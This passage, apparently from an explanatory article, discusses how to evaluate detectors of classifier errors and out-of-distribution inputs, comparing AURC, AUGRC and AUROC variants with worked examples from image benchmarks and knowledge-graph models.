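| 2 | ID, right | 0.00 | ID, wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | ID, wrong | 0.33 | ID, right | 0.33 |
| 4 | OOD, right | 0.25 | ID, right | 0.25 |
| 5 | ID, right | 0.20 | ID, right | 0.20 |
| 6 | OOD, right | 0.17 | ID, wrong | 0.33 |
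| 7 | OOD, wrong | 0.29 | OOD, right | 0.29 |
| 8 | ID, right | 0.25 | OOD, wrong | 0.38 |
| 9 | ID, wrong | 0.33 | OOD, right | 0.33 |
| 10 | OOD, wrong | 0.40 | OOD, wrong | 0.40 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the answer rate, which papers call coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average of the ten risks, and lower is better.

| Measure | Confidence detector | Novelty detector |
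|---|---|---|
| AUROC for OOD items | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| AURC | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The novelty detector is perfect at finding OOD items but worse at finding errors. A single point on the curve may not show this, since both detectors have a risk of 0.20 when the system answers five queries.

Selective risk also has a minimum that depends on the model. With only six right answers available, a system that answers eight queries gets at least two wrong, so its risk is at least 0.25 whatever detector it uses. In general, with c right answers available and k queries answered, the minimum is 1 − c/k, or zero if c is at least k. One experiment in the rewritten knowledge-graph preprint used a DistMult model that answered only 10.6% of FB15k-237 queries correctly. At an answer rate of 85%, the minimum risk was 87.6%, and a detector based on confidence and entity frequency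 had a risk of 88.2%. This detector was nearly as good as possible at that answer rate, but a reader could not tell that without knowing the minimum.

### The case for errors and the case for novelty

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors should be judged by how well they catch a classifier's errors. The stated goal of most papers on OOD detection is to catch these errors, but their experiments test whether a detector finds outliers. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. It also requires a boundary between outliers and ordinary variation, which is subjective when only the appearance of the images has changed. Jaeger and colleagues accept testing against outlier labels when there is no underlying task, as in anomaly detection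 on unlabelled data.

The counterargument is that novelty can matter even when the answer is right. A sepsis program that rules out sepsis in a COVID-19 patient may well be correct, but the hospital still needs to know that a new kind of patient has arrived. In the register example, the model correctly guessed that Cleo works in York, although she had never appeared with a workplace. An editor might want to check such a lucky guess, but error labels count it as a success.

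Whether a benchmark scores detectors on predicting errors or novelty should depend on what happens after a query is flagged. If the system withholds the answer, errors are the right target. If someone collects data or retrains the model in response, novelty may be better. A benchmark can report both scores for the same queries.

The AUROC for errors can be misleading when a detector changes the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its score. A method that improves the classifier can also score lower than one that doesn't. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a network that learns to estimate a classifier's confidence in the true class, had a higher AUROC for errors than a dropout baseline, but dropout had also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout did better on the AURC, which reflects both error detection and classifier accuracy,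 with 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet (lower is better).

### A flaw in the area under the curve

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric. Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later argued against it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Selective risk divides by the number of answers given, so an error among the first few has a very large effect. In a test of 1,000 queries, an error on the first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th.

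Traub and colleagues instead divide the wrong answers by the number of all queries, answered or not, and call the result generalized risk. The novelty detector's mistake on its second query then gives a risk of 0.10 instead of 0.50. The area under this curve, AUGRC, has a simple formula, where "acc" is the model's accuracy on all queries:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for errors) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

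For the confidence detector this gives 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, and for the novelty detector 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. The second term is the same for both because it depends only on the model. It would remain even if a detector ranked every error above every correct answer.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 detectors on six image datasets, and the top three differed between the two metrics on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored better on AURC than another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking of errors. A few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled images caused this. A knowledge-graph test has the same vulnerability, because a true answer that nobody has recorded looks like a confident mistake.

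At one fixed threshold, selective risk is still the right figure for a user because it estimates the chance that an answer the system gives is wrong.

### Rare OOD items

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD items are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Take a detector that catches 90% of OOD items and wrongly flags 10% of ID items, and apply it to 10,000 items:

| Share of OOD items | OOD items flagged | ID items flagged | Precision |
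|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are OOD. If 1% of items are OOD and a detector catches 90% of them with a 10% false alarm rate, about eleven out of twelve alarms are false. To raise precision to 50% while still catching 90% of OOD items, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.9%.

Benchmarks also vary in OOD prevalence, often by accident. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID test images. One of its near-OOD collections has 49,000 images and another, NINCO, has 5,879, so OOD images make up 52% of the first test and 12% of the second. The same detector would have 91% precision on the first and 54% on the second, so precision and the area under the precision-recall curve can't be compared between the two tests unless someone reweights the items to a common prevalence.

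### Tied scores

AUROC gives half credit for ties, and selective risk needs a similar rule. Suppose support look-up gives seven queries the same lowest score, two of those seven answers are wrong, and the system answers five of the seven. The reported risk can then range from 0, if the program happens to list the right answers first, to 0.40, if it lists the wrong ones first. The fair figure is the average over all possible orders of the tied queries. The expected number of errors is 5 × 2/7 = 1.43, which gives a risk of 1.43/5 = 0.29.

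Rounding can also create ties. A very confident classifier gives many images a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that using the maximum softmax probability to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.95 at 64-bit precision, 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.69 at 16-bit precision. A new detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would appear to beat the 32-bit baseline by nine points, even though the baseline has the same AUROC at 64-bit precision.

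### Thresholds chosen on old data

Comparing detectors at the same answer rate requires sorting the whole test set first. A deployed system can't, because it must decide on each query as it arrives, using a threshold fixed earlier. Suppose the threshold accepts 85% of familiar queries and 20% of novel ones. If 30% of later queries are novel, the answer rate falls to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 20% = 65.5%.

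A detector's answer rate can drift even without a temporal shift. One experiment in the rewritten preprint set each detector's threshold to answer 85% of the queries in one part of WN18RR, then applied the same threshold to another part. There, a detector that used only confidence and frequency answered 83.7% of queries and got 47.0% of those answers wrong, while one that also used support counts answered 85.4% and got 48.0% wrong. When both answered exactly 85%, the detector with support counts was better by 0.03 points. Results for a fixed threshold should therefore include the answer rate as well as the risk.

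### One detector, three averages

The rewritten preprint also contains an example where the verdict on a detector depends on how its AUROC is averaged. The model is ComplEx, an embedding model that, unlike DistMult, can score a triple and its reverse differently. The missing-support score is 0 if both entities in the model's answer have support in their roles, ½ if only one does, and 1 if neither does. The AUROC measures how well this score separates wrong answers from right ones, as judged by the held-out record.

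On FB15k-237, the first ComplEx models answered 10% of queries correctly. Four to six more passes through the training data, with a different training method, raised this to 44%. The AUROC of the missing-support score then fell from 0.689 to 0.364, so missing support had become a sign that the answer was right.

Answers with unsupported tails were still usually wrong (about 91%), but their share of all answers had dropped from 56% to 9%. Among answers with a supported tail, 70 to 71% were wrong if the head had support and only 28 to 30% if it did not. A likely reason is that the test excludes answers already in the training data. If those data record physics as Marie Curie's field, the correct answer to a test query about her field must be a second one, which is hard to guess. A query about her place of birth has only one answer, so its head usually has no support, and the answer may be easier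 to find. The experiment does not establish the cause, because several parts of the training changed together.

An AUROC compares pairs of wrong and right answers, and the pairs can be chosen and weighted in several ways. The table gives averages over three training runs. The preprint includes a repeat of the experiment on CoDEx-S, a smaller graph.

| Pairs compared | FB15k-237, first model | FB15k-237, stronger model | CoDEx-S, first model | CoDEx-S, stronger model |
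|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.689 | 0.364 | 0.729 | 0.430 |
| Pairs within the same relation | 0.781 | 0.455 | 0.704 | 0.483 |
| Within relations, each relation weighted equally | 0.744 | 0.551 | 0.820 | 0.565 |

The first row asks whether a wrong answer from anywhere in the graph tends to score above a right one. It matters to an editor who works through a single list of suspicious answers from all relations. For the stronger model on FB15k-237, only 1.7% of these pairs have both answers in the same relation. The figure therefore depends mostly on whether the detector ranks hard relations above easy ones:

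0.017 × 0.455 + 0.983 × 0.362 = 0.364

The second row suits an editor who checks one relation at a time. A relation with E wrong and C right answers contributes E × C pairs, so relations with many of both get the most weight. The relation between people and their professions accounts for 8% of the FB15k-237 queries but 41 to 43% of these pairs.

The third row weights relations equally and includes only those with at least one wrong and one right answer. The last two rows can differ substantially. For example, if one relation has 20 wrong and 20 right answers and an AUROC of 0.40, and another has two of each and an AUROC of 0.90, the average weighted by pairs is about 0.40 and the equal average is 0.65. In one run of the stronger model, missing support was associated with errors in 74 relations, with correct answers in 34, and with neither in 29.

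The first row alone would suggest that missing support signals a right answer, while the third alone would suggest that it weakly signals an error. Researchers should choose between them based on the intended use, before they know the results. The preprint added this breakdown by relation only after the results were known.

A detector that learns from past errors how to use support doesn't need a sign fixed in advance. On CoDEx-S, adding support counts to a simple learned detector gave a real benefit with both models, lowering AURC by 0.114 with the first and by 0.006 with the stronger one.

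### Equal treatment

A detector's value depends on the model it works with, so a comparison should use the same model for every detector. Zhang and colleagues do this for detectors that can be added to a trained classifier. Methods that retrain the classifier can't share one, so the results list each classifier's accuracy next to the AUROC. On CIFAR-10, the training method CSI had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.895, against 0.880 for the maximum softmax probability, but CSI's classifier mislabelled 8.8% of familiar images, compared with 4.9% for the other classifier.

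Detectors should also be tuned under equal rules. For detectors added after training, OpenOOD runs an automatic search and keeps the settings with the highest AUROC on the separate validation images. For methods that change the training, it uses the developers' published settings where possible, so tuning effort may still differ between methods. The rewritten preprint gives an example of a matched search, selecting from the same three settings on the same separate data for each version of a learned detector.

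Choosing a method's settings on the test data inflates its score even when all the settings are equally good. If random error in the measured AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is independent between settings, the best of 20 settings will score about 0.019 above their average.

Access to outliers also gives a detector an advantage. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure scored 0.948, while the best detector without sample outliers or retraining scored 0.906. Zhang and colleagues list methods that train on outliers as a separate group. In a temporal test, a detector that learns from the model's errors in the calibration period has a similar advantage, so it is fair to compare it only with detectors that have access to the same errors.

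### How certain is a ranking?

Training the same method with a different random seed can change its score. The first version of OpenOOD trained each method once, while version 1.5 trains each three times, except on the full ImageNet. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the detector OpenGAN had an average AUROC of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs, so a single run would be an unreliable measure of its performance.

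An average can also hide disagreement between runs. In one CoDEx-S comparison, adding support counts to the detector lowered the risk at an 85% answer rate by an average of 0.46 points. Of the 939 queries answered in each run, the detector with support counts kept two fewer right answers in the first run, one fewer in the second and 16 more in the third.

Researchers use the bootstrap to check how the ranking depends on the particular test items, which varying the seed does not show. The bootstrap draws items from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. Traub and colleagues drew 500 such sets for each dataset, ranked the 13 detectors on each and averaged the ranks. They then tested every pair of detectors for a significant difference, correcting for the number of comparisons.

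The significance test is the weaker part of this procedure. The resampled sets reuse the same data, so drawing 5,000 of them instead of 500 would make even tiny differences significant without adding evidence. The share of sets on which one detector beats another is easier to interpret. Traub and colleagues also warn against choosing a detector by its average rank alone, because a detector whose rank varies a lot can have a worse average than one it usually beats.

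Drawing single items assumes that they are independent, which is rarely true of a knowledge graph. If a model has a poor vector for one person, it may get all the queries about that person wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, 20 for each of 50 people, and the errors for the same person have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured error rate is then larger by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

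The 1,000 queries carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. If the error rate is 40%, its standard error is 4.0 percentage points, but resampling queries individually in a bootstrap would give about 1.5.

The remedy is to resample whole entities, each with all its queries. Queries also share tails, so a careful analyst would also resample by tail and report the wider interval. For dated data, the analyst can resample whole months or quarters, because one event may affect many items at once. But resampling can't add changes that never occurred, such as a second jump in DNS requests in the network-traffic data. Testing on more changes requires other datasets or several cutoff dates, preferably with non-overlapping test periods.

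The analyst should score both detectors in a comparison on the same resampled sets and record the difference each time. The detectors' separate intervals may overlap even if one wins on almost every set, because a hard set lowers both scores. If detector A beats B on 61% of the sets and both beat C on 99%, the data support ranking A and B above C but not A above B, so numbering them first, second and third in a table would overstate the evidence.

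### Separate results for each shift

Jaeger and colleagues tested detectors on several kinds of shift and found that none of the published methods beat simple softmax baselines across the whole range. The table compares two detectors for a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURCs, so lower is better.

| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
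|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unfamiliar subclasses of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Random corruptions | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |
| Average of all six | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Average of the three tests with new content | 0.316 | 0.304 |

The maximum softmax probability has the better average across all six tests, but Mahalanobis distance has the better average across the last three. A benchmark designer could therefore reverse the ranking just by choosing which tests to include. The house-number test makes up about 40% of each detector's six-test total because errors are so common in that test.

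The separate rows are more useful because they show that Mahalanobis distance helps with some new classes and does worse when known classes change in appearance. A temporal benchmark can give the same detail, with one row for each kind of novelty at every cutoff date. If users need a single number, the benchmark's designers should weight each row by how often users expect to see that kind of item, and publish the weights before testing any detector.
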